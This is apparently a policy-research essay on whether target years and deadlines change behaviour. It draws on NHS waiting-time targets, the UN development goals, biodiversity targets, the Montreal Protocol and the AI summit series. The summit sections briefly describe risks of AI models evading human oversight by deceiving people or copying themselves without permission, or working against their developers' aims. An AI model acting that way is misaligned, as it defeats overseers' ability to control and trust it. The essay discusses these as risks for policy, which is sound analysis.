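Reported performance improved sharply. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. In March 2003, hardly any patients in England had waited more than 12 months for hospital admission, compared with 10% of those on the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, which had not adopted the star ratings. Ambulance services had been supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes since 1996, but some managed only 40% in 1999–2000. After the target became central to their star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

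Some of this was gaming. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours of entry. Others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Doctors reported that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government measured performance, a distortion that only a dated check can produce. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed reported this.

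The worst case that Bevan and Hood describe closely fits the two-task model. A major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, and that is probably an undercount.

These examples don't show how common gaming was. Most came to light through particular inquiries, and nobody systematically audited the figures, which the hospitals largely supplied. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported improvement was genuine. They recommend proper audits, more in-person inspections, and some randomness in what inspectors check.

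Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007) went further in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* by comparing England with Scotland. The two countries shared a health policy until 1999, when the UK government handed control of Scotland's health service to a Scottish administration, which did not adopt the English regime. Subtracting the Scottish change in waits from the English one removes the effect of causes common to both countries, leaving an estimate of the regime's effect. The number of people waiting more than six months fell by about 20% relative to Scotland, and the number waiting more than 12 months by nearly 60%. Scotland also had a maximum wait of 12 months, but hospitals there faced little penalty for missing it, and its target seems to have done much less than the English ones.

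The follow-up, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, used the records of patients whom hospitals had actually treated. The average wait fell by 13 days relative to Scotland, and the wait at the 90th percentile (the point that one patient in ten exceeds) fell by 55 days. The shortest waits grew by about a day. The researchers then looked for damage to care that the targets did not cover:

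| What they checked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Non-emergency admissions | Up 11% relative to Scotland |
| Emergency admissions and length of stay | No detectable change |
| Urgent cases admitted within 14 days | Fell relative to Scotland, but the gap began to open before the targets |
| Deaths within 30 days, all admissions | Down 0.33 percentage points, from an average of 1.7% |
| Deaths within 30 days, emergency heart attack patients | Down 2.1 points, from an average of 15.8% |
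| Patients taken off the waiting list, temporarily or for good | More in hospitals under more pressure from the target |

The last row is the main evidence of gaming. Patients did not count towards the target if a hospital "suspended" them as not ready for treatment or removed them from the list. For each percentage point increase in the share of a hospital's waiting patients who would breach the target unless treated that quarter, suspensions rose by about 2%, removals by nearly 3% and admissions by a little under 1%. But hospitals under more pressure did not have higher death rates, so Propper and colleagues think the changes to the lists either reflected better management or were too small to affect outcomes overall.

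They also point out that their measures of quality are crude and cover only patients who received treatment. A suspended patient waited longer than the figures showed, and a removed patient may never have had treatment at a hospital. An eye patient who went blind after a cancelled follow-up would not appear in a death rate either. Hardly anyone had collected data on displaced care, which is a problem for researchers looking for it, as it was for the officials who left it out of the targets. So a finding of no harm is weaker evidence here than usual. Still, death is an important outcome, and if hospitals had neglected other patients on a large scale, death rates would probably have reflected some of the effect.

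*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* examines the four-hour target for emergency departments. According to its abstract, reprinted in Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018), the target cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. It also distorted some medical decisions, as doctors treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital at considerable cost. Yet mortality fell by 14%, so shortening waits and keeping patients alive look more like tasks that help each other than tasks that compete.

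The English evidence supports a moderate version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's worry. Waiting times did fall, but gaming was fairly widespread and some patients whose care had no target suffered badly. Still, unmeasured work shows no sign of the collapse that the builder's case would suggest. Propper and colleagues offer some reasons why the policy may have worked. Most people agreed that long waits were a problem, so staff may have treated the targets as a mission. The government also announced the steps years ahead, which gave hospitals time to reorganise, and provided extra money.

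An indicator and a date achieve little without such conditions. The government has promised that by July 2029 the NHS in England will meet its target of 92% of patients starting treatment within 18 weeks. Kirby (2026), in *NHS likely to fall 'a long way short' of waiting times target*, reports that only about 65% of waits are that short and that the NHS has not met the standard for around a decade. The headline draws on the Health Foundation's *Two years down, three to go* (2026), which projects that, on recent trends, 92% of patients would be treated within 35 weeks by 2029. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) argues that the government's competing demands on the NHS make the service unlikely to achieve any of its goals.

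### Countable and uncountable AI goals

An AI ministry with a plan for 2030 can count the firms that have adopted AI, the money that investors have committed and the incidents that developers report. It has no agreed indicator for loss of control. If its minister gets credit only for what the ministry can count, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that staff time will move towards adoption and investment, even if all the staff think loss of control matters more. Incident counts would be a poor target for reducing that risk, because a ministry that promised to halve reported incidents could succeed by discouraging reports, and a disaster that has never happened adds nothing to the count. How far staff time would move is an empirical question, and the English record suggests that the shift could be partial.

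People who favour near-term priorities can reply that countable harms should come first because officials can check whether action on them works. A ministry that spends money on fighting deepfake fraud can see within a year or two whether losses are still rising, and try something else if they are. It may not learn for a decade whether spending on preventing loss of control was useful, and advocates can defend almost any programme because no result would count against it. Taxpayers can also fairly expect to know what their money achieved. On this view, the tilt towards measurable goals is partly a sensible response to not knowing what works, rather than just a bias.

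This is a good argument for giving measurable harms more weight, but not for giving them all the effort. If doubts about whether the work does any good halve the value of the unmeasured goal in the illustration, the best split of the ten units is eight for the measured goal and two for the unmeasured one, because the first units given to a neglected goal are worth the most. This assumes diminishing returns. If a small team working on loss of control would achieve nothing until it reached some minimum size, two units might be wasted, and the department would have to choose between a serious effort and none.

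Some goals are also easier to check than others, and even the easy ones can be measured badly. Waiting times are among the easiest things to measure in health care, yet the official figure for emergency departments was 19 points higher than the figure patients reported. Officials can check some work on severe risks, such as the safety frameworks that New York and Illinois will require, though a company could game that check by publishing a vague framework on time.

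## What did earlier global target years change?

Global target years cover nearly every government and usually carry no penalties, so they are a closer comparison for what governments now promise about AI by 2030 than England's waiting-time targets, which covered one health service and came with penalties. Four sets of global dates have a long enough record to judge: the UN's development goals for 2015, their successors for 2030, a series of biodiversity targets, and the phase-out dates for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

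Critics complain that governments miss target years and that target years draw effort away from other things. The two complaints need different evidence. A government can miss a target because it never tried to meet it, in which case the target probably diverted very little effort. It can also meet a target by neglecting related work. Researchers can show that a government missed a target by comparing its promise with the final figure. To show diversion, they have to look at work that had no target and estimate how it would have gone if the government had not set targets for other work.

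That estimate is difficult when every country adopts a goal at once. Propper and colleagues could compare English hospitals with Scottish ones, but researchers studying the UN's goals have no such comparison group. They can compare progress before and after a goal, but then the result includes the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time, such as a new drug or an economic boom in China. They can compare things that had a target with things that did not, but if targets draw effort away, the things without one will have got worse as a result, and the comparison will make the target look better than it was. They can also check whether a goal had a larger effect on the governments with most reason to respond. Researchers have tried all of these methods on the UN's goals, and none is as good as the comparison between England and Scotland.

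### The Millennium Development Goals for 2015

In September 2000, leaders of 189 countries adopted the UN's Millennium Declaration, which UN officials turned into the eight Millennium Development Goals the following year. The goals covered poverty and hunger, primary schooling, gender equality, child deaths, maternal health, infectious diseases, the environment, and a "global partnership" on matters such as aid and debt. They had 21 targets and 60 indicators, and most of the targets were due in 2015.

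Officials measured progress toward the Millennium Development Goals from 1990, so ten of the 25 years to the 2015 deadline had passed before the goals existed. The world met the target of halving extreme poverty about five years early, but much of the fall was in China, where rapid growth had begun long before 2000. We therefore learn little about a target's effect from whether the world met it, and more from whether progress sped up after 2000.

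Friedman (2013), in *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, looked for turning points in 19 of the MDG indicators across developing countries. Using yearly country data from 1990 to 2010, Friedman tested every year from 1992 to 2008 as a possible turning point for each indicator and kept the one that fitted best. Testing 17 years makes it more likely that a turning point will appear by chance, so Friedman required much stronger evidence than usual for each one (a probability of about 0.003 instead of 0.05). Friedman did the same for nine indicators outside the goals, such as crop production, military spending and lung cancer rates. Any acceleration in 2000 or earlier cannot be an effect of the goals.

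| Trend, all developing countries | 19 goal indicators | 9 comparison indicators |
|---|---|---|
| No change in pace | 10 | 6 |
| Sped up in 2000 or earlier | 6 | 0 |
| Sped up in 2001 or later | 1 | 1 |
| Slowed down | 2 | 1 |
| Model did not work | 0 | 1 |

Debt payments were the only goal indicator that began improving faster after 2000, at about the time the United States and the European Union promised new debt relief. The trend in infant deaths changed in 1999, and the trend in HIV among young people changed in 1997.

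Friedman suggests that the goals largely formalized campaigns already running in the 1990s. The comparison indicators fit this explanation, since progress on none of them sped up before 2001. But some of those campaigns had their own deadlines. In 1990 the World Summit for Children set ten-year goals for children's health, nutrition and education, so an earlier deadline might explain part of the progress that Friedman's test does not attribute to the 2015 deadline. Effective HIV drugs and a new strategy for treating tuberculosis also arrived in the mid-1990s, and the study cannot separate the effects of these causes.

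The cutoff at 2000 is also a little fragile. The turning point for tuberculosis falls in 1999, 2000 or 2001, depending on which countries are in the sample, and the one for aid ranges from 1999 to 2002. Friedman acknowledges that an average over all developing countries could hide a change in one region.

Progress in Africa probably sped up after 2000. In *Change of Pace* (2017; journal version 2018), McArthur and Rasmussen counted how many countries improved faster after that year and tested whether the average country's rate of progress had changed. Progress sped up on most indicators in low-income countries and in sub-Saharan Africa. McArthur and Rasmussen estimate that between 20.9 million and 30.3 million more people survived than if earlier trends had continued, about two-thirds of them in sub-Saharan Africa, and that at least 74 million more children finished primary school. Results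 were mixed for hunger, water and sanitation, and the environmental indicators showed no systematic acceleration.

Nearly all the width of that range comes from child deaths, for which the estimate runs from 9.7 million to 18.7 million lives. According to Brookings' research summary, *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era*, McArthur and Rasmussen estimated what would have happened otherwise in two ways. Extending each country's 1990–2000 trend gives the larger figure. Extending the 1996–2001 trend gives the smaller one, because child deaths were already falling faster by then. Counting the improvement of the late 1990s as part of the old trend therefore removes about half of the apparent gain, which agrees fairly well with Friedman.

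McArthur and Rasmussen do not claim that the goals caused the acceleration, and they say cause and effect are difficult to trace. HIV accounts for 7.7 million of the lives, and the campaign for HIV treatment had its own momentum. Their figures do show why a missed target is poor evidence that the target failed. The world missed the target for child deaths, and another 8.8 million children would have lived if every country had met it. Yet child deaths fell faster in the years when the target applied than in the years before.

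### What the 2015 numbers pushed aside

In *The Power of Numbers*, Fukuda-Parr, Yamin and Greenstein (2013) bring together 11 case studies of individual goals and targets and conclude that all of them diverted attention from other important objectives. These objectives were often part of broader programmes that governments had agreed at UN conferences in the 1990s and were still carrying out when the goals were introduced.

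The schooling goal counted children in primary school, and the quality of education, adult literacy and secondary schooling got less attention. The targets for gender equality covered only one of the 13 points that governments had adopted in Beijing in 1995. Officials tracked maternal health mainly through the ratio of mothers' deaths to births, which is hard to measure in the countries where it is highest, and the wider programme on reproductive rights from the 1994 Cairo conference received less attention. Measles caused about 4% of child deaths, but measles vaccination became one of only three indicators for them, perhaps because vaccines are easy to deliver.

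These are mostly judgements by specialists about their own fields, and specialists may overrate how much governments would have done without the goals. Aid budgets allow a rougher test that is easier to check. The figures that Fukuda-Parr and colleagues collected are yearly averages of what rich donor governments committed, in 2011 dollars, with each item's share of the aid that donors assign to particular sectors:

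| Purpose of aid | 1995–2000 | 2001–2006 | 2007–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All social services | $15.8bn (43%) | $30.7bn (57%) | $46.2bn (55%) |
| HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases | $0.4bn (1%) | $2.1bn (4%) | $5.7bn (7%) |
| Water and sanitation | $3.6bn (10%) | $3.8bn (7%) | $5.9bn (7%) |
| Economic infrastructure | $11.8bn (32%) | $11.5bn (21%) | $18.2bn (22%) |
| Agriculture | $2.8bn (7%) | $2.8bn (5%) | $4.6bn (5%) |
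| Food crops (part of agriculture) | $0.16bn (<1%) | $0.10bn (<1%) | $0.24bn (<1%) |

Aid for social services crowded out aid for economic infrastructure and agriculture as a share of the total, but the case is weaker in dollars because total aid of this kind more than doubled over the whole period. For six years, aid for social services nearly doubled while aid for infrastructure and agriculture stayed roughly flat. Aid for those two sectors then grew too. Only aid for food crops clearly fell, dropping by more than a third from a very small base before recovering.

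The table suggests that a number and a date are not enough to attract attention. Hunger had both, but Fukuda-Parr and colleagues still describe it as one of the "poor cousins" among the targets, along with employment. Leaders took up food and farming after the 2008 price crisis, a focusing event unrelated to the 2015 deadline. Water also had a target, but its share of aid fell. HIV did very well, but Nattrass, who wrote the case study on it, argues that activists got HIV into the goals and then used the goals to raise more money. On that reading, the goals amplified an existing campaign.

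### A direct test of diversion

The Millennium Development Goals included universal primary schooling but had no target for secondary schooling, which gave researchers an unusually clean comparison. *The Millennium Development Goals and Education* (Bisbee, Hollyer and colleagues, 2019) starts with a model of a leader who gains something, such as aid or prestige, by reaching the target. The leader does nothing new if the country already meets the target, and ignores the target if it is so distant that pursuing it would upset too many supporters at home. Between those extremes, the leader raises primary enrolment to the target and funds this partly by cutting secondary schooling. Leaders who answer to well-informed voters already provide more primary schooling, so they should respond less.

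Bisbee and colleagues studied school enrolment in 114 countries from 1980 to 2010. After 2000, primary enrolment grew faster, especially in countries whose governments publish little data. The gap between primary and secondary enrolment also widened, though less where governments were more accountable. Their methods gave conflicting results on whether elections or transparency explained this difference. They found no sign that the effects came through foreign aid.

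The gap between primary and secondary enrolment can widen because primary enrolment jumps while secondary enrolment carries on as before, and Bisbee and colleagues acknowledge that the gap alone cannot show whether this happened. When they looked directly at enrolment above primary level, they found no clear change after 2000 once they accounted for aid. That suggests governments put extra effort into primary schools, but does not show that they cut back on secondary ones. Because the study splits every country's history at the same year, they cannot rule out the effects of other events around 2000, and they say they are not making causal claims.

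They also point out that such a shift need not be harmful. When more children finish primary school, more can start secondary school later, so the two tasks may help each other, as shorter waits and lower death rates apparently did in English hospitals.

### The Sustainable Development Goals for 2030

The goals for 2030 cover far more than the earlier ones, including quality of education, inequality, cities and oceans. They have 169 targets, compared with 21 before, so a government can find several that match what it was going to do anyway.

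A team of 61 scholars reviewed more than 3,000 studies of the political effects of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, published between 2016 and April 2021. They looked for changes in how people talk, in laws and policies, and in institutions, and found mostly changes in how people talk. Governments cite the goals in their documents, and 176 countries had presented progress reviews at the UN. Some governments had created new units or coordinating bodies. But the scholars found little evidence that governments had moved substantial money or written more demanding laws because of the goals. Paraguay adopted its development plan for 2030 in 2014, a year before the goals existed, and never merged the two.

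The review relied mainly on English-language journal articles and came too early to capture the pandemic's effects. It also relied on the original researchers' judgements about cause, and many of them assumed that the goals caused any change after 2015 that was in line with them. That assumption should exaggerate the goals' influence, which makes the modest result more convincing.

If the goals moved little money, they cannot have diverted much, although writing progress reviews takes officials' time. The scholars found that countries tend to put the social and economic goals ahead of the environmental ones, and that this matches those countries' long-standing development policies. All the goals also have the same deadline, so the deadline is unlikely to be the cause.

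The United Nations' *For over a decade, the Sustainable Development Goals have delivered results* (2026) gives the newest official count, which covers the 139 targets that have trend data. Of these, 36% are on track or making moderate progress, 49% are moving too slowly, and 15% have fallen below their 2015 levels. The SDG Transformation Center's *Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026) finds fewer than 20% of targets on track and none of the 17 goals likely to be achieved by 2030. The two counts use different methods, and part of the gap probably comes from the UN grouping "moderate progress" with "on track".

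The UN credits the goals with large gains, including safely managed drinking water for nearly a billion more people and a 30% fall in new HIV infections from 2015 to 2024. Unlike McArthur and Rasmussen, who studied the previous goals, the UN does not compare these gains with earlier trends, so its figures don't show how much of the progress the goals caused. Development aid fell by 23.1% in 2025 even though the deadline was approaching. This was the largest yearly drop on record and returned aid to roughly its 2015 level.

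A decade ago, the UN had data for only half of the indicators for the 2030 goals, and it now has data for nearly all of them. The goals seem to have caused this increase, since few governments would have collected so much data unprompted. A goal that lacks an indicator may therefore gain one later, which matters for AI policies that governments frame around the 2030 goals.

### Biodiversity targets for 2010, 2020 and 2030

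Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 UN treaty, have set themselves target years three times. In 2002 they promised a significant reduction in the rate of biodiversity loss by 2010, but nobody had defined "significant" or had a reliable single figure for the current rate. The convention's official assessment in 2010 concluded that the world had missed the target. The assessors could not say definitively that the world had achieved any of the 21 subsidiary targets.

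The members then agreed on 20 targets for 2020 that were more specific, known as the Aichi targets after the Japanese prefecture where they met. Down To Earth (2020), an Indian environmental magazine that saw the final assessment early, reported that governments had fully achieved none of the 20 and partially achieved six. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Global Biodiversity Outlook 5* (2020) used a lenient scoring rule, counting a target as partially achieved if governments had achieved at least one of its elements.

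CIEEM's *UN's Fifth Global Biodiversity Outlook Highlights Failure in Meeting Aichi Targets*, a summary by a British professional body for ecologists, lists the target for protected areas as one of the six. Mongabay's *We are failing to save the planet's species, finds UN report* (2020) adds that governments had nearly reached the promised area of marine and freshwater reserves. Area is easy to measure and easy to increase, because a government can designate land or sea that few people want to use. The target also included well-managed reserves covering the places that matter most for wildlife, and progress on that part was slower. Average protection of those key areas is only 45%, according to the UN's 2026 figures.

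The countable part of the target did best, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict, but this is only weak evidence of diversion. Without an area target, governments might have created fewer reserves and managed them no better. Some results that were harder to achieve also improved. The rate of deforestation fell by a third, and Mongabay reports that conservation work in that decade prevented the extinction of up to seven mammal and eighteen bird species.

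In 2022, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted 23 targets for 2030. Xinhua's *COP17 faces test of turning biodiversity pledges into action* (2026) describes the first global progress report, released in October 2026. Countries had acted on all 23 targets, but progress was not entirely positive on any of them. Countries had set national targets that were less ambitious than the global ones, and were falling short even of their own. In August, the convention's head, Astrid Schomaker, said that fewer than half of the national targets countries had assessed were on track.

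One of the largest gaps is in cutting subsidies that harm nature, such as some payments for farming or fishing. Governments are supposed to cut harmful incentives by at least $500 billion a year by 2030, but an analysis by the climate website Carbon Brief, cited by Xinhua, found that only about 5% of countries had set themselves a figure. Some countries blamed vested interests. People who lose a subsidy notice at once, while the benefits of keeping a wetland go to everyone and take years to appear.

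Rich countries have also fallen behind on funding. They were supposed to provide at least $20 billion a year to poorer countries by 2025, but reported public finance averaged about $4.4 billion a year from 2020 to 2023. The final shortfall may be smaller, because these figures predate the deadline and depend on what countries reported.

At the conference in Yerevan that followed, governments agreed on a list of priorities that includes subsidies and finance, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). In a closing speech published by the Convention on Biological Diversity (2026), Schomaker spoke of "overlooked targets". So some of the 23 targets get overlooked even though they all share one deadline.

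### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. British scientists had reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica only two years earlier. Researchers suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, had caused the hole, but they had not yet established this. Most of the extra cancers would have appeared decades later. An agenda built around target years seems likely to neglect a risk that is severe but so uncertain and distant.

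The negotiators set deadlines for limiting the chemicals rather than a target for the ozone layer itself. Each government promised to keep its production and consumption of CFCs below a stated percentage of an earlier level, with consumption calculated as production plus imports minus exports. Few companies made CFCs, and DuPont alone supplied about a quarter of the world's total, so most of the numbers came from a small set of factories and from customs records.

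The first schedule was fairly weak, but the members tightened it twice within five years:

| Decision | CFC limits for developed countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at the 1986 level from mid-1989, cut by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Complete phase-out by the start of 1996 |

An unusual procedure let them do this quickly. Expert panels review the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. A member can then propose an adjustment, which the treaty's secretariat circulates at least six months before a meeting. If the members cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. The new dates bind every member about six months after the formal notice,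 including any that voted against them, without ratification. This procedure works only for chemicals already on the list. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

Other parts of the treaty gave countries reasons to join and comply. Members banned imports of CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later banned exports to them. Developing countries got about ten extra years, and from the early 1990s a fund that richer members pay into covered their agreed costs of switching. Switching was also feasible because makers of spray cans could already use other propellants, and chemical companies were selling substitutes for refrigeration within a few years.

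Since then, countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

The Montreal Protocol's staggered dates allow something close to the comparison that the UN's goals lack. Developed countries sharply cut their use of CFCs in the early 1990s, while many developing countries, which faced no limit yet, were still increasing theirs. The developing countries' totals then fell as their own freeze in 1999 and phase-out in 2010 took effect. Some economists argue that the treaty mainly recorded cuts that the big producing countries already wanted to make, and DuPont did see a market for substitutes. That may explain a good part of the early progress, but if cheaper substitutes had been the whole explanation, use should have fallen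 everywhere at about the same time.

The treaty also had gaps. It limits production and consumption, so gas already inside old refrigerators and foam could leak legally. Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and the members did not add these to the list of controlled gases until 2016. The treaty still helped the climate a great deal, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases too. In 2018, scientists measuring the atmosphere reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, after every country should have stopped making it. Official production figures alone would not have shown the rise. The scientists later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell again within a couple of years.

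### When dates changed behaviour

| Goals and due date | What governments counted | Met? | Did behaviour or pace change? | What lost out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Development Goals, 2015 | 60 indicators, such as child deaths and primary enrolment | Some; the child deaths target missed | Progress faster after 2000 in many poor countries, though part of it began earlier; cause unproven | Probably education quality and reproductive rights; secondary schooling only relative to primary |
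| Sustainable Development Goals, 2030 | 169 targets | Most off track in 2026 | Mostly language, plus much better data | Little evidence of diversion |
| Biodiversity, 2010 and 2020 | Rate of loss; then 20 targets, including protected area | No; six of the 20 partially | More reserves, slower deforestation | Quality of reserves lagged; diversion unproven |
| Biodiversity, 2030 | 23 targets, including $500bn of harmful subsidies | Off track in 2026 | Some action on every target | Subsidy reform and finance lag despite having figures |
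| Montreal Protocol, stepwise from 1989 | Tonnes of each chemical made and used | Almost entirely | Yes, and in step with each group's dates | Climate effects of substitutes, until 2016 |

The Montreal Protocol had binding dates, few producers, workable substitutes, money for poorer countries and a quick way to change the schedule. Since it had all of these at once, the comparison cannot show which mattered most.

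Harmful subsidies and CFCs are both easy to count, and both had numerical targets with deadlines. But unlike CFC producers, farmers and fishing fleets who lose a subsidy have no substitute product to sell, and a government that keeps paying them loses no trade. Within the 2015 goals, HIV and hunger had the same deadline, but work on HIV advanced further because it had organised campaigners and new drugs. Target years seem to have helped most where people were already campaigning and had a solution ready, which is close to Kingdon's account of policy windows.

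The ozone case also suggests that a deadline can work for a risk that is hard to measure, if the cause of the risk can be counted. The New York and Illinois laws similarly count an input, with a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. But scientists can estimate how much ozone a tonne of CFC will destroy, and nobody can yet estimate how much harm a training run will cause.

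## Did the AI summit cycle push safety off its own agenda?

The AI summit series began in 2023 as a meeting about safety. The declaration from the February 2026 summit did not contain the word "safety". Each host draws up its own programme, and no treaty carries the work of one meeting into the next, whereas members of the Montreal Protocol kept meeting to tighten limits they had already accepted. The summit dates contributed to the change, since a host needs results to announce on the day, but one of those dates probably also prompted about seven AI companies to publish safety plans. The hosts' preferences seem to explain more of the change than the dates do.

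### What governments put first at each summit

Representatives of the European Union (EU) and 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, begins with AI's opportunities and mentions everyday concerns such as bias, privacy and fairness. Most of the rest is about frontier AI. The signatories said the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misused them or accidentally lost control of them. They promised to study the risks together and write policies suited to them. They also agreed to meet again in 2024, and the UK government (2023) announced on the opening day that the next hosts had already been chosen.

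At Seoul in May 2024, safety became one of three goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both main texts, a short declaration by the leaders of ten countries and the EU and a longer statement by ministers from 27 countries and the EU. The ministers put safety first and were more specific than the Bletchley signatories. They wrote that severe risks could come from a model that helps non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or from one that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Their statement therefore included loss of control, which has no agreed indicator. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, reports that China attended but did not sign. China has signed at the other three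 summits.

In Paris in February 2025, the signatories listed six priorities, starting with wider access to AI. Safety appeared in the second, where "safe" was the fifth of seven adjectives describing the AI they wanted. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted companies' earlier commitments in a short paragraph near the end, but the only AI risks they named were those to "information integrity". The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the text with 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a higher count of 64. The United States and Britain did not sign.

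The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 has seven themes. The third is "Secure and trusted AI", and the others include access to AI resources, economic growth, science and skills.

| Summit text | Signatories | What comes first | Uses of "risk" | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Opportunities, then frontier risks | 18 | Named, briefly |
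| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Safety | 22 | Named, with examples |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Access to AI | 1 | Absent |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries and two organisations | Access to AI resources | 0 | Absent |

The words "risk", "safety" and "harm" do not appear in the copy of the New Delhi declaration that the Embassy of India, Belgrade, published as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). An essay from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) also points out the absence of "risk" and "safety". The closest passage concerns security. It states that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and then recognises voluntary measures led by industry. "Voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration.

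CEPA's figure of "some 91 countries" is slightly too high. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that 88 countries and organisations had endorsed the declaration by 21 February and that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined. Two of the 91 are organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, which leaves 89 countries.

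The Seoul ministers used the word "risk" 22 times. Nine months later, the Paris signatories used it once. Word counts are a crude measure because the texts differ in length and governments can write "risk" many times without committing to anything, but a drop this large is hard to attribute to drafting style.

Negotiators do not seem to have caused this by cutting disputed paragraphs in the last hours to get a deal, though the bargaining experiments of Roth and colleagues suggest a deadline could have that effect. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February, eight days before the New Delhi summit, already lacked both words. It was a revised draft, so somebody may have removed them earlier. EU governments had also approved the Paris text four days before that summit opened, according to the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

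### What the Seoul deadline achieved

On the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the summit in France, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In a framework, a company typically describes how it will test its models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if a model reaches a stated level. Some also say when they would stop development. These actions depend on a model's capabilities, but the deadline for publishing the frameworks was 10 February 2025.

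Three of the 16 companies (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) had frameworks when they signed. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), only one more company anywhere, the start-up Magic, had published one by September 2024. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, reported that ten of the 16 had failed to meet every part of the promise. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

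It is a little harder to establish how many signatories had published some kind of framework by the deadline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists the frameworks that existed in December 2025. Ten of the original 16 signatories are on the list. The other six (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) are probably the six that received an F in February. If so, ten companies had published something by the deadline, of which six met every part of the promise and four, including Meta and xAI, fell short.

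That would mean seven of the 13 companies that still owed a framework produced one in the nine months they had, and the other six still had none ten months after the deadline. Four more companies have signed since Seoul, and two of them, Magic and NVIDIA, are on METR's list. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, found that the eight signatories without a framework included all three Chinese signatories.

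Some of these companies might have published anyway, since their competitors were doing so and the EU was drafting a code of practice that asks for similar documents. But all 16 faced roughly the same pressures before and after the deadline, and most of the new frameworks appeared shortly before it. So the deadline probably affected when companies published, though its effect on whether they published at all is less clear. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025), a memo by Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, credits the regular schedule with turning talk into firm commitments. Organisers of the earlier summits attended the workshop behind the memo, so they were partly judging their own work, but the record on frameworks mostly supports that conclusion.

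The frameworks themselves are weak. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve existing frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues note that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap without new science.

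Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Their measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped", and they tended to describe open research questions instead. In METR's summary, eleven of the twelve frameworks cover chemical or biological weapons. Four name loss of control or something very close to it, such as a model that copies itself or works against its developer's aims, though several others cover the related risk of automated AI research.

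The companies that took part did publish, which is easy to count, but they delivered much less of the content that is hard to measure. This resembles what happened in the English hospitals, where the measured part of the job improved most. Still, most of these companies had no public plan for severe risks before Seoul, so it would be wrong to say that the deadline made their handling of loss of control worse.

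A publishing deadline also doesn't make companies keep the commitments they publish. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all met the 2025 deadline or came close. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a July 2026 assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, whose reviewers found that all four had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

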